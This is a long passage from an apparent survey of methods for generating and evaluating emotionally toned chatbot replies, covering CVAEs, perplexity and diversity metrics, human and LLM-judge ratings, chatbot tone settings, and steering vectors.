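A perplexity of 37 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely ones. In MojiTalk's test, perplexity was 130.6 for the sequence-to-sequence model, 36.9 for the CVAE and 38.3 for the Reinforced CVAE. Zhou and Wang cite the fall from 130.6 to 36.9 as one of the results that confirm their methods.

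The comparison probably unfairly favors the CVAE over the sequence-to-sequence model. If z came from the recognition network, it contained information about the real reply that helped the CVAE's decoder, and perplexity leaves out the KL term that penalizes this information.

The size of the omission can be estimated from MojiTalk's published figures, although Zhou and Wang do not make this calculation themselves. The CVAE's reconstruction loss was 42.2 nats per reply, and a perplexity of 36.9 corresponds to ln 36.9 ≈ 3.61 nats per token. The average reply would then have

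42.2 / 3.61 ≈ 11.7 tokens

For replies of that length, the total loss of each model is

sequence-to-sequence model: 11.7 × ln 130.6 ≈ 57 nats
CVAE: 42.2 + 27.0 ≈ 69 nats

With the KL term included, the CVAE's perplexity would be about 370, compared with 130.6 for the other model. This estimate is rough because the same method gives a different figure, 11.0 tokens, for the Reinforced CVAE on the same test replies, so the losses and perplexities may come from slightly different measurements. The Reinforced CVAE's total is still higher than the sequence-to-sequence model's, at about 65 nats against 53.

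The estimate also depends on how Zhou and Wang drew z. They write that z comes from the prior network in testing, but they don't specify how they drew it for perplexity, either in the paper or in the instructions released with their code. If they used the prior network, z contained no information about the real reply, and no KL term is missing. It seems unlikely that they did, because the CVAE's perplexity is lower by the equivalent of nearly 15 nats per reply, and it is hard to see how random numbers drawn without using the reply could make it so much easier to predict.

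Even if z came from the recognition network, the CVAE is not necessarily the worse predictor. The 69 nats are an upper limit on its loss, because CVAE training works with a lower bound on log p(y | x, e), and the true loss could be below 57. A closer estimate would draw many values of z from the recognition network for each reply and average

p(y | x, e, z) × p(z | x, e) / q(z | x, e, y)

The fraction p/q corrects for drawing z from a distribution that depends on the reply. Without an estimate that includes this correction, MojiTalk's perplexities are not good evidence that the CVAE predicts replies better.

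Zhao and colleagues had already reported their results more fully in 2017. On telephone conversations, they gave a perplexity of 35.4 for a model without z and 20.2 for their CVAE, along with the CVAE's KL divergence of 11.36 nats per reply. By these figures, the improvement outweighs the KL divergence only if replies average more than about 20 tokens. In *Variational Transformers for Diverse Response Generation*, Lin, Winata and colleagues (2020) reran MojiTalk's CVAE on the same data and also used KL divergence as a standard measure alongside perplexity.

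Some researchers use perplexity differently, to measure fluency. Ruan and Ling measured how well a separate language model, trained on the same Weibo conversations, could predict the generated replies. ECM had the lowest, and therefore best, perplexity at 8.0, compared with 14.2 for Emo-CVAE and 14.9 for the plain CVAE. But only 26% of ECM's replies were distinct, and stock sentences are easy to predict. Ruan and Ling acknowledge that more varied replies generally score worse on this measure. A low perplexity can therefore mean that the replies are fluent or merely that they are common.

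### Counting different words

Researchers usually measure variety with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in all the generated replies divided by the total number of words. They also calculate it for sequences of two or three words, and the ratios for one, two and three words are often called Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3. For example, the replies "I'm so sorry" and "I'm so happy" contain six words, four of them different, so the ratio for single words is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. They contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, so the ratio for two-word sequences is 3/4 = 0.75.

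| Who wrote the replies | Single words | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 0.0353 | 0.370 | 0.757 |
| Reinforced CVAE | 0.0160 | 0.118 | 0.337 |
| CVAE | 0.0191 | 0.131 | 0.365 |
| Sequence-to-sequence model | 0.0061 | 0.0199 | 0.0362 |

In MojiTalk's test, the CVAE's ratio for two-word sequences is more than six times that of the sequence-to-sequence model, but only about a third of the human ratio. The gap between the two models is far too large to be measurement error, and it fits Zhou and Wang's published examples, in which every reply from the sequence-to-sequence model begins with "I'm".

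The ratios are so low because they fall as the amount of text grows. MojiTalk's test set has 32,600 replies, or about 380,000 tokens if they average 11.7 each. With a vocabulary of 20,000, the ratio for single words could not exceed about 0.05, even if every word in the vocabulary appeared. The same model would have a much higher ratio on a hundred replies, so ratios from studies with different amounts of text are not comparable.

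Length has a similar effect. Zhou and Wang attribute the Reinforced CVAE's lower ratios to its more emotional replies, but this model also tends to string sentences together, and longer replies alone would lower the ratios.

A high ratio doesn't mean that the replies make sense. The CVAE's off-topic reply "you can't do it bc you're in my mentions" adds several unusual word sequences, and random words would score even higher. The ratios also don't measure whether a new z leads to a different reply to the same message, so a model with one fixed but distinctive answer to each message would get an excellent score.

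Zhao and colleagues designed a test closer to that question. They collected several suitable replies to each message and compared them with several generated ones. Precision measures how close each generated reply comes to its nearest suitable one, and recall measures how close each suitable reply comes to its nearest generated one. In one version, two replies matched if both served the same purpose in the conversation, such as asking a question or making a statement. Recall rose from 0.514 for the model without z to 0.604 for the CVAE, while precision fell from 0.736 to 0.704. The CVAE's replies covered more of the suitable replies but matched them less closely, a tradeoff that a type-token ratio cannot measure. A similar test for emotional replies would need several human replies to the same message for each emotion, which are expensive to collect.

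### Newer classifiers and language models as judges

Researchers still use emotion classifiers to evaluate large language models, but some now use a ready-made one and keep it out of training. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of making a model follow an instruction more closely, including an instruction to answer as if feeling a given emotion. The researchers scored the answers with an existing classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They counted an answer as a success if the classifier scored the requested emotion above 0.5. They chose each method's settings on one set of prompts and measured success on another.

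With Llama 3 8B, the instruction alone succeeded 69.3% of the time, averaged over six emotions. SpotLight, a method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of the model's attention, reached 92.7%. InstaBoost, Guardieiro and colleagues' own method, reached 88.0%.

The emotion classifier does not check whether an answer addresses the question, so emotion accuracy needs to be read alongside a measure of relevance. When asked to define art while feeling sad, the model with a strong SpotLight setting wrote about its deep sadness and never mentioned art. The answer expresses the right emotion, so a classifier that reads only the answer could easily accept it. A language model judge that also saw the question gave the answer 0 out of 2 for relevance. This SpotLight setting was stronger than any considered for the main comparison, so the 92.7% does not come from answers this extreme.

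Language models can also score the emotion itself. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score how strongly each reply expressed an emotion, from 0 to 100. Without steering, replies from Qwen2.5-7B already averaged 69.5, probably because the test questions described emotional situations and often asked how the speaker felt. With the strongest steering vector, the average rose to 84.2. GPT-4o's score for how well the steered replies preserved the meaning of the originals fell from 90.6 with weak steering to 76.8 with the strongest.

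To check GPT-4o's emotion scores, Yong and colleagues had two people score ten replies for each of eight emotions. The average correlation between GPT-4o and the people was 0.752, not far below the 0.826 between the two people. Yong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a dependable substitute for human raters. The correlation was 0.890 for surprise but only 0.574 for sadness, and a correlation of 0.574 from only ten replies has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9.

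The weak result for sadness matters because sadness had the largest relative gain in two of the three models tested. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-70B, the sadness score rose from 61.3 to 91.2. Correlation also does not show whether GPT-4o's scores are too high overall. If GPT-4o gave every reply 20 points more than people did, the correlation would still be perfect. GPT-4o's agreement with another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 0.773, but the two models may share the same bias.

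Yong and colleagues made their steering vectors from pairs of neutral and emotional replies, and used a language model's scores to keep only the clearest examples. The prompt for the emotional replies asked for emotion words and figurative language, and the scoring instructions give the highest marks for the same features. The vectors may therefore push a model towards the vivid style that the judge scores highly. "You were late again" could be a furious reply, but it would score poorly.

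### Checks for a sound evaluation

Every model in a comparison should get the same number of attempts per message. If a system reranks its replies, researchers can report accuracy for both the first reply and the chosen one, using a classifier that had no part in training or selection. They can also score human replies in the same way as a point of reference, and score the model's replies against randomly reassigned labels. Any accuracy that remains with random labels does not come from following the requested emotion.

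The classifier or judge also needs checking on generated replies, separately for each model and emotion. People should label a random sample that includes replies the classifier rejected, to find any that did express the intended emotion. With 200 labelled replies, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about seven percentage points, which is enough to tell 98% from 70% but far too imprecise to confirm the Reinforced CVAE's lead of 0.7 points.

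A lead that small also needs to be checked over several training runs. Zhou and Wang warn in their instructions that the CVAE's results depend on which saved version of the sequence-to-sequence model it starts from, so a single run of each model cannot show whether the lead comes from a better method or a better starting point.

The most direct test of control in a CVAE is to generate two replies, changing only the emotion label and keeping the message and the random numbers used to sample z fixed, then show people both replies side by side and ask them to match each to its label. If they can't, a high classifier score is no evidence of emotional control.

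## What human raters find

Researchers ask people to judge emotional replies in two main ways. Raters can score one reply at a time, for example by answering yes or no to whether it expresses anger, or choose the better of two replies to the same message. Scores give an absolute figure, such as the share of replies meant to be angry that people find angry, but people use scales differently. Choosing between two replies avoids that problem and makes small differences easier to notice. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five versions of these designs on conversations with chatbots and found that none was clearly best.

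The result of a pairwise test also depends on which system is used for comparison. Excluding ties, raters preferred EmoStance in 85.7% of comparisons with a version whose control signal was switched off. Jin and colleagues found no clear preference between EmoStance and an ordinary prompted copy of the same language model.

People often disagree about emotion, so a study should also report how well its raters agreed. The share of rater pairs who gave the same answer is a poor measure by itself, because some agreement happens by chance. Two raters who each answer "no" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of replies. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

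κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the share of pairs that agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A high value means that these raters applied much the same standard, which other readers may not share.

### ECM's raters and its classifier

Zhou and colleagues picked 200 messages at random and had ECM answer each one under each of the six emotion labels. Three annotators scored every reply 0 or 1 for whether it expressed the requested emotion, and 0, 1 or 2 for content, meaning how natural and suitable the answer was.

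Fleiss' kappa was 0.757 for emotion and 0.441 for content. Given the published spread of scores, two annotators would have agreed about 90% of the time on emotion and 65% on content. Kappa is lower for content partly because of the scale, since Fleiss' kappa treats scores of 1 and 2 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 0 and 2.

The table gives the share of replies in which the annotators found the requested emotion.

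| Requested emotion | Model with no label | Label embedding only | ECM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 25.7% | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Like | 33.7% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Sad | 7.7% | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Angry | 5.2% | 16.2% | 21.7% |
| Disgust | 3.8% | 15.7% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.2% | 36.3% | 42.4% |

The classifier had found the requested emotion in 77.3% of ECM's replies. The human average leaves out the label "other", which the classifier's average may include, but this cannot explain much of the gap. If each label came up equally often and the classifier accepted every "other" reply, it would still have accepted about 73% of the remaining replies.

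Careless annotators are also an unlikely explanation, because the three agreed so well. But their task differed from the classifier's. The classifier had to choose one of six categories, so it could call a faintly irritated reply "angry" because nothing else fitted better, while the annotators could answer no. ECM may also have learned the classifier's mistakes from its training labels.

The label clearly affects the emotion that readers perceive. Annotators found anger four times as often in ECM's "angry" replies as in those of the model with no label. Most of the average improvement came from the label's embedding, as the classifier's scores also indicated. For anger, ECM's lead over the embedding-only model is 5.5 percentage points on 200 replies, which could be chance.

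Only 27.2% of ECM's replies both expressed the requested emotion and got the top score for content, compared with 22.8% for the model with the embedding alone and 9.0% for the model with no label. Replies that expressed the emotion were more likely to get the top content score than those that did not (64% against 42%), probably because "happy" and "like" were easy labels for both emotion and content. ECM's angry replies averaged only 0.98 out of 2 for content, compared with 1.22 for the model with no label.

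Still, when the annotators chose between systems, they preferred ECM to the model with no label by 61.4% to 38.6%, and to the embedding-only model by 56.9% to 43.1%.

### MojiTalk: a better fit to the emoji, but not a better reply

Zhou and Wang had five crowdworkers judge each of 100 randomly chosen items. For each item, the workers saw a tweet and two replies, one from a CVAE and one from the sequence-to-sequence model. In one test, they chose the better reply to the tweet. In a separate test, they also saw the emoji and chose the reply that fitted it better. Both tests allowed ties, and Zhou and Wang excluded workers who failed to call a tie between two identical replies.

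| Question | Model | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply to the tweet | CVAE | 42.4% | 43.0% | 14.6% |
| Better reply to the tweet | Reinforced CVAE | 40.6% | 39.6% | 19.8% |
| Better fit to the emoji | CVAE | 48.4% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Better fit to the emoji | Reinforced CVAE | 50.0% | 19.6% | 30.4% |

Raters found that the CVAE's replies fitted the emoji better than the simpler model's, which supports the classifier's ranking of the two models. Reranking may have helped here as well. The CVAE's replies were no better as responses to the tweet, where the difference between 42.4% and 43.0% is three judgments out of 500.

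This is a little surprising, since the CVAE's replies were much more varied, but workers can't see variety in this kind of test. A worker who sees one reply that starts with "I'm sorry" can't tell that the model that wrote it starts nearly all its replies with "I'm". The CVAE got no credit for avoiding this repetition, and its occasional off-topic replies counted against it.

In separate tests of fit to the emoji, the Reinforced CVAE lost less often than the plain CVAE. Excluding ties, it won 72% of the time and the plain CVAE won 65%. Zhou and Wang did not compare the two directly, and with 100 items in each test, the difference could be due to chance.

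All five workers agreed on 32% of items, four on 33%, three on 31%, and at most two on 5%. Zhou and Wang consider this reasonably reliable. They did not report a kappa, but these counts allow a rough estimate. About 63% of pairs of workers agreed, and chance alone would produce about 36%, so

κ ≈ (0.63 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.42

That is close to the agreement on content in ECM's study, and well below the agreement on emotion.

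Zhou and Wang also ran a simplified Turing test, in which workers saw a tweet with one human reply and one from the Reinforced CVAE and had to say which was human. They chose the machine's reply in 18% of cases, could not tell in 27%, and chose correctly in the other 55%. Correct answers were therefore about three times as common as wrong ones, whereas the two would have been about equally common if the replies had been indistinguishable.

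### Emo-CVAE: correcting for an uneven sample

Ruan and Ling had six native Chinese speakers who knew Weibo well compare Emo-CVAE's replies with those of other models. The raters judged each pair of replies on both content and emotion.

A random sample would have contained mostly pairs in which the classifier had accepted both replies. Ruan and Ling instead sorted the pairs into four groups, or strata, by which replies the classifier had accepted, and took 30 from each. This ensured that the raters saw enough of the rare cases. For the comparison with the plain CVAE, the results on emotion were:

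| Replies accepted by the classifier | Share of all pairs | Emo-CVAE preferred | Plain CVAE preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 82.73% | 23.9% | 13.3% | 62.8% |
| Only Emo-CVAE's | 15.17% | 59.4% | 6.7% | 33.9% |
| Only the plain CVAE's | 1.36% | 12.8% | 42.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 0.74% | 32.2% | 10.6% | 57.2% |

Ruan and Ling reported the four groups separately. To estimate the result for a typical pair, each group has to count in proportion to its real share:

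Emo-CVAE preferred: 0.8273 × 23.9 + 0.1517 × 59.4 + 0.0136 × 12.8 + 0.0074 × 32.2 ≈ 29%

The same calculation gives 13% for the plain CVAE and 58% for no preference. Raters usually have no preference, but when they do, they still favor Emo-CVAE by about two to one.

The difference looks larger in the table because the most striking row, 59.4% against 6.7%, covers only about 15% of pairs. Weighting the four rows equally would also put the share of pairs with no preference at 50% rather than 58%. It would not exaggerate the gap between wins and losses, because it would also give too much weight to the plain CVAE's best row, which covers even fewer pairs.

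Equal weights exaggerate Emo-CVAE's lead over ECM. With equal weights, Emo-CVAE gets 36% of preferences and ECM gets 23%, but weighting by the real shares gives about 30% and 24%. The classifier accepted both replies in 92% of the pairs, and in those pairs the raters' preferences did not differ significantly.

About half of Emo-CVAE's lead over the plain CVAE comes from pairs in which the classifier had accepted both replies. Raters apparently noticed differences in emotional expression that the classifier's yes-or-no check missed. On content, after reweighting, raters preferred Emo-CVAE 39% of the time and the plain CVAE 26% of the time, and had no preference 34% of the time, so Emo-CVAE's stronger emotional control does not seem to have made the content of its replies worse.

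These estimates are rough because the largest group has 83% of the weight but only 30 pairs. The raters also differed a lot. In the group where the classifier had accepted only Emo-CVAE's reply, raters preferred that reply 59.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

Pairwise choices cannot confirm Emo-CVAE's 97.9% emotion accuracy, because "no preference" could mean that both replies expressed the requested emotion well or that neither did. Ruan and Ling did not ask raters whether each reply expressed that emotion, although Zhou and colleagues had done so for ECM.

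### Rating a steered language model

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested emotional control in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They used style vectors, a kind of steering vector, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

The 190 participants were native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotions in text. There were 19 prompts, and ten people rated the texts for each. Every participant read 48 texts, one for each combination of six target emotions and eight strengths. They scored each text from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for how easy it was to understand. The table gives the average score for the target emotion.

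| Target emotion | Strength 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |

Steering made five of the six emotions stronger, so people do notice this kind of control. The exception was surprise, whose average fell from 1.47 to 1.18. Anger was hard to convey, as it was for ECM, but disgust became one of the strongest emotions.

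Stronger steering eventually made the texts harder to understand. Diallo and colleagues put the safe limit at a strength of about 0.15, but the emotions were still faint at that strength, with disgust scoring only 1.98 out of 7. At 0.25, disgust reached 4.54, but clarity had fallen from 5.83 to 4.66, and at 0.35 clarity was 2.77. Fear was easier to strengthen without losing clarity. At 0.25, it scored 4.03 for emotion and 5.22 for clarity, so the best setting depends on the emotion.

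Diallo and colleagues also scored the texts with an emotion classifier. Across the eight strengths, its average scores had a mean correlation of 0.776 with the human averages. The correlation was above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, but only 0.157 for surprise. These figures measure agreement on emotion scores, although the paper's abstract describes them as agreement on quality. Because they compare averages, they show that the classifier can track the effect of increasing the strength, but not whether it scores individual texts accurately.

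The classifier and the participants also differed. At the highest strength, the classifier's scores for disgust and fear neared their maximum, while the participants' average ratings stayed below 5 out of 7. When the target was anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, and it mostly detected disgust instead. Participants noticed more anger, disgust and sadness. A measure that allows only one emotion per text cannot record this mixture.

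Individual participants often disagreed. Diallo and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when differences between scores come entirely from the texts and 0 when they come entirely from the raters and chance. It was between 0.24 and 0.43 for a single rater, excluding surprise, and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the average of ten raters. Averages like those in the table are therefore fairly dependable, but they are a weak guide to how a particular user will read a particular reply.

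Most of the prompts were also writing tasks, such as comparing coffee with tea, and none continued over several turns. The study shows that people can recognise a steered emotion in text, which is easier than judging whether that emotion suits someone's message.

### What a single reply cannot reveal

Replies that are good individually can still be repetitive over a conversation. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, studied the tactics people and language models use to support someone in distress, such as giving advice, asking questions or validating feelings. Human supporters reused a tactic in their next message 27% of the time, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all older models by now, did so between 50% and 56% of the time. Users tended to be less willing to talk to a chatbot again when it repeated tactics more, although the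 correlation was weak (−0.287).

Raters who see only single replies may reward habits that become tiresome in longer conversations. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that language models' replies tended to start by paraphrasing what the person had written and validating their feelings. A reader may find one such reply attentive, but in *MATE* (2025), people who had longer conversations with GPT-4o complained about this style. One described "generic, surface-level empathy statements" built from keywords in their own messages. To catch this, raters need to read or take part in whole conversations. Smith and colleagues found that comparing complete conversations worked best when the differences between models emerged only after several turns.

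The raters of ECM, MojiTalk and Emo-CVAE judged whether the wording of replies matched a label, but nobody asked them whether the replies seemed sincere. Whether readers care who wrote a message seems to depend on its purpose. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people relationship advice written by humans or by GPT-4, and varied who they said had written it. In the first of two experiments, with 641 participants, GPT-4's advice scored higher for quality than the human advice (4.02 against 3.58 out of 5), and the stated author made no significant difference.

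Earlier studies that Festor and colleagues review mostly found the opposite. People saw less empathy in a message once they believed a machine had written it. The new result may be partly due to the choice of texts, which were the ones previous readers had found most human. The participants were also judging advice meant for someone else.

Thanks and apologies depend more than bragging or blaming on the sender meaning them. In an experiment in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), labelling a man's message as AI-assisted lowered participants' average rating of his warmth from 5.83 to 4.75 when he was apologising and from 5.59 to 4.76 when he was thanking someone. The label made no significant difference when he was bragging or blaming. An apology can therefore score well on wording and still be received badly.

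Raters also bring their own norms about which emotions are acceptable and how openly to express them. Ruan and Ling's six raters were experienced Weibo users, a sensible choice for judging Weibo-style replies, but people with such similar backgrounds could all approve of a reply that older readers, or Chinese speakers elsewhere, would find rude. About half of Diallo and colleagues' participants lived in the United Kingdom, and 62% identified with Western or European culture. Jin and colleagues warn that emotion labels can carry biases about politeness, indirectness and humour. A chatbot for a different group of users needs raters from that group.

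## Setting emotional tone in large language models

Large language models already write fluent replies in almost any tone, so a developer who wants a cheerful chatbot no longer has to train one from scratch. The developer only has to select the tone and its strength. The simplest way is to ask for the tone in the prompt. Two research systems, V-VAE and SAGE, keep a latent variable but express it in ordinary words. Steering vectors change the model's internal activations while it writes.

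| Method | Where the emotion enters | What supplies variety | What needs training | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE | A label for the prior network and usually the decoder | z, sampled once per reply | The whole chatbot | Nothing, since a label is either on or off |
| Written instruction | The prompt | Random choice of words | Nothing | Words such as "slightly", or preset levels |
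| V-VAE | A list of readable traits | Random traits and random choice of words | The decoder | The choice of trait |
| SAGE | Emotion words that the model writes before the reply | Random choice of those words and of the reply's | The model | A number added to a word's score |
| Steering vector | The model's internal activity | Random choice of words | Nothing in the model, but someone has to extract the vector | A coefficient, α |

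### Asking for a tone in words

A CVAE receives the emotion label separately from the message. A large language model can instead receive the emotion as a written instruction in its context, so p(y | x, e) becomes p(y | x′), where x′ is the message with a phrase such as "reply warmly" added. The language model processes this phrase like any other text.

Developers and users can give written instructions about tone in several places. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, the company's programming interface has a separate field for instructions about tone and goals, which take priority over the rest of the prompt. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, an "output style" sets the tone by changing the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation. Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* suggests asking for "a professional but enthusiastic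 tone".

ChatGPT also lets users choose a personality from a menu. As of September 2026, the options are Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI gives sample replies to someone who asks whether they are overthinking a message that a friend read an hour ago without answering. The Efficient reply begins "You are assuming intent from silence", while the Cynical one includes the line "people ghost their own laundry longer than that". Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported in December 2025 that users could now adjust warmth and enthusiasm too. Each can be set to More, Default or Less.

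Anthropic has moved away from menus, announcing in *Styles are moving to skills* the removal of Claude's Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets. Users' own styles become "skills", which they can switch on with a typed command. Users can also describe the tone they want in their general instructions.

ChatGPT's personality settings are broader than ECM's emotion labels. None corresponds to sadness or disgust, and the Cynical personality is meant to be irreverent but not hostile, so a user who wants an angry reply has to ask for one.

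Other text in the context can also weaken a tone setting. OpenAI warns that a saved preference for serious answers may override the chosen personality, and that an email draft will follow the user's instructions for that email rather than that personality. In a CVAE, the label always enters at the same point and has no competing instructions, but the decoder may still make little use of it.

Variety in replies now comes mostly from choosing each word at random. Developers used to control this through temperature, a number that makes improbable words more or less likely, and top_p, which excludes the least probable ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out both settings for its newest models and adjust the tone through the prompt. To get more varied replies from these models, a developer can generate several or use the prompt to ask for variety, but there is no equivalent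 of z that can be resampled while everything else stays fixed.

### A latent variable that people can read

The 268 numbers in z in MojiTalk's CVAE have no known meaning. *V-VAE* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces such numbers with traits written in words. The traits cover catchphrases, emojis, tone, nicknames, the relationship between the speakers, the mood and topic of the conversation, personality and hobbies. For example, the tone might be "irritable" and the relationship "friend".

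During training, an existing language model with a fixed prompt serves as the recognition network, inferring each trait from the context and the real reply. From "ugh, traffic is the worst", it could infer an irritable tone but no hobby. When the text does not reveal a trait, the system randomly samples a value according to its frequency in the training data. A second language model, the decoder, learns to generate the real reply from the context and the traits.

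The training loss still has the two parts familiar from a CVAE:

loss = −E_q[log p(y | x, z)] + KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z))

Suppose 5% of the training replies with a known tone are irritable. If the first language model identifies a reply as irritable, q gives that tone probability 1, and the KL divergence for this trait is ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats. If it finds no tone, q equals the prior, and the divergence is 0. Both values depend only on the fixed prompt and on counts from the data. Training changes only the decoder, so the KL term is constant and cannot affect which decoder is best. Lin and colleagues therefore leave it out.

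Keeping the language model fixed removes one cause of posterior collapse, because the model cannot learn to copy the prior. But in a CVAE, the KL penalty also limits how much information z carries about the reply. V-VAE has to rely on its short list of traits to set that limit.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests how much this limit matters. They replaced the list with a free-form explanation of why the chatbot had given its reply. The loss of a decoder based on LLaMA3-8B fell from 1.69 to 0.54, but 43.9% of the replies it generated contained the character's catchphrase, compared with 8.6% of human-written ones. The explanations probably revealed much of the real reply, so the decoder learned to rely on information it would not have when generating new replies.

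V-VAE's prior is also cruder than MojiTalk's. It does not depend on the context and treats the traits as independent, so a random draw could combine the nickname "darling" with the relationship "stranger".

Lin and colleagues trained their models on 12,729 conversations between people and chatbots, after 30 annotators rewrote replies that did not sound human. In separate conversations, they counted how often replies contained a character's catchphrase, emoji or hobby, where the best result is the rate closest to the human rate rather than the highest.

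| Who wrote the replies | Catchphrase | Emoji | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 8.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen-7B, trained on the conversations alone | 5.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen-7B with V-VAE | 9.7% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | 81.2% | 83.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt with two examples | 14.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

With only a prompt, GPT-4o-mini put the character's catchphrase and emoji into most replies. It mentioned hobbies far less often, but still about three times as often as people did. Adding two examples corrected most of the excess but almost eliminated emojis. V-VAE came closer to the human rates for all three, which suggests that training can teach a model when to leave a trait out.

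None of these counts measures emotional tone, even though tone is one of V-VAE's traits. On an emotion test from another benchmark, DialogBench, Qwen-7B's score rose from 30.7 to 34.4 with V-VAE, while training on the conversations alone lowered it to 24.6. But that test measures how well a model recognises emotion in a text, and no one has tested whether V-VAE's decoder writes an irritable reply when the trait is "irritable".

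SAGE goes a step further and has the model write the latent variable itself. Zhang and Jaitly (2025), in *SAGE*, used the language model Mixtral 8x7B to add notes on emotion and motivation to 181,388 Reddit conversations. They then trained the same model to produce a note on the user's state, a note on its own emotion and motivation, and finally the reply. If s stands for these notes, training maximises

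log p(s, y | x) = log p(s | x) + log p(y | x, s)

The first term serves as a prior network, because the model learns which states suit the conversation. The notes are fixed in the training data, so training requires no recognition network or KL penalty.

A developer can change the state without retraining. The score from which the model calculates a word's probability is called a logit, and adding 1 to it multiplies the word's odds by e ≈ 2.72. If "humor" has a 10% chance of being the model's motivation, adding 1 raises this to

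(0.10 × 2.72) / (0.10 × 2.72 + 0.90) ≈ 23%

The reply then follows from whichever word the model chose. Unlike a CVAE's label, this adjustment makes an emotion more likely without requiring it.

The final version of SAGE won nearly twice as often as the original Mixtral when language models judged the two on 2,544 scenarios. But Zhang and Jaitly had also trained SAGE further on replies that Mixtral had picked from 16 candidates, and its replies had shrunk to about a quarter of their original length. A fairer test of the notes compared two models trained on the same Reddit conversations, one with notes and one without, and the judges preferred the one with notes.

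SAGE's emotional range is probably narrow. Zhang and Jaitly kept only conversations in which every message scored above 0.4 for positive sentiment, so the training data contained few angry or sad exchanges. In simulated conversations, the model selected "supportive" for itself more often than any other emotion.

### Steering vectors

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. If angry and calm replies differ in h in a consistent way, adding that difference to h should make a reply angrier. To find it, researchers take pairs of neutral and emotional replies to the same message, average h over each reply, and subtract:

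Δ = h(emotional) − h(neutral)

The usual method then averages Δ over many pairs, so that differences in topic largely cancel out, and scales the result to a length of 1. This gives the steering vector v. During generation, the model replaces h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. The model's weights stay the same, and the prompt need not mention the emotion.

The method assumes that an emotion corresponds to roughly the same direction in different texts. Reichman and colleagues tested this with neutral sentences rewritten to express emotions. In several models, the emotion directions in these sentences closely matched those in human-written texts in five languages, with average cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.94 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

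Yong and colleagues call their version EmoVec. For each of eight emotions, they used 80 scenarios to extract a vector and another 80 to test it. In one scenario for anger, the reader's partner has spent much of the couple's emergency fund without asking. A model answered each extraction scenario twice, once without emotion and once with emotion as vivid as possible.

EmoVec's published equations do not match the usual method. After calculating the average shift for an emotion, they subtract it from every Δ, when it is normally the signal that researchers want to keep. Suppose that the first number in h represents anger and the second represents whether the scenario is about money. Three scenarios might give these shifts:

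(4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 0)

Their average is (4, 0), which points towards anger alone. Subtracting it leaves

(0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 0)

The anger is gone, and only the topic remains. The next steps remove the strongest directions of variation shared by the remainders for all emotions, then take the strongest direction left for each emotion as v. Yong and colleagues themselves describe the remainders as noise from the scenarios.

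Some emotion could remain after the subtraction, because real replies differ in how angry they are as well as in topic. But the last step does not distinguish v from −v, so the resulting vector could just as easily make replies calmer as angrier. EmoVec's scores rise for nearly every emotion, which would be surprising if the vectors were calculated this way. The most likely explanation is that the equations misdescribe the calculation, but checking this requires the project's code.

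The table shows GPT-4o's scores for emotional intensity, out of 100, at different values of α.

| Model and emotion | α = 0 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of eight emotions | 69.5 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, disgust | 54.7 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, disgust | 51.3 | 61.6 | 54.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-70B, trust | 77.0 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 76.9 |

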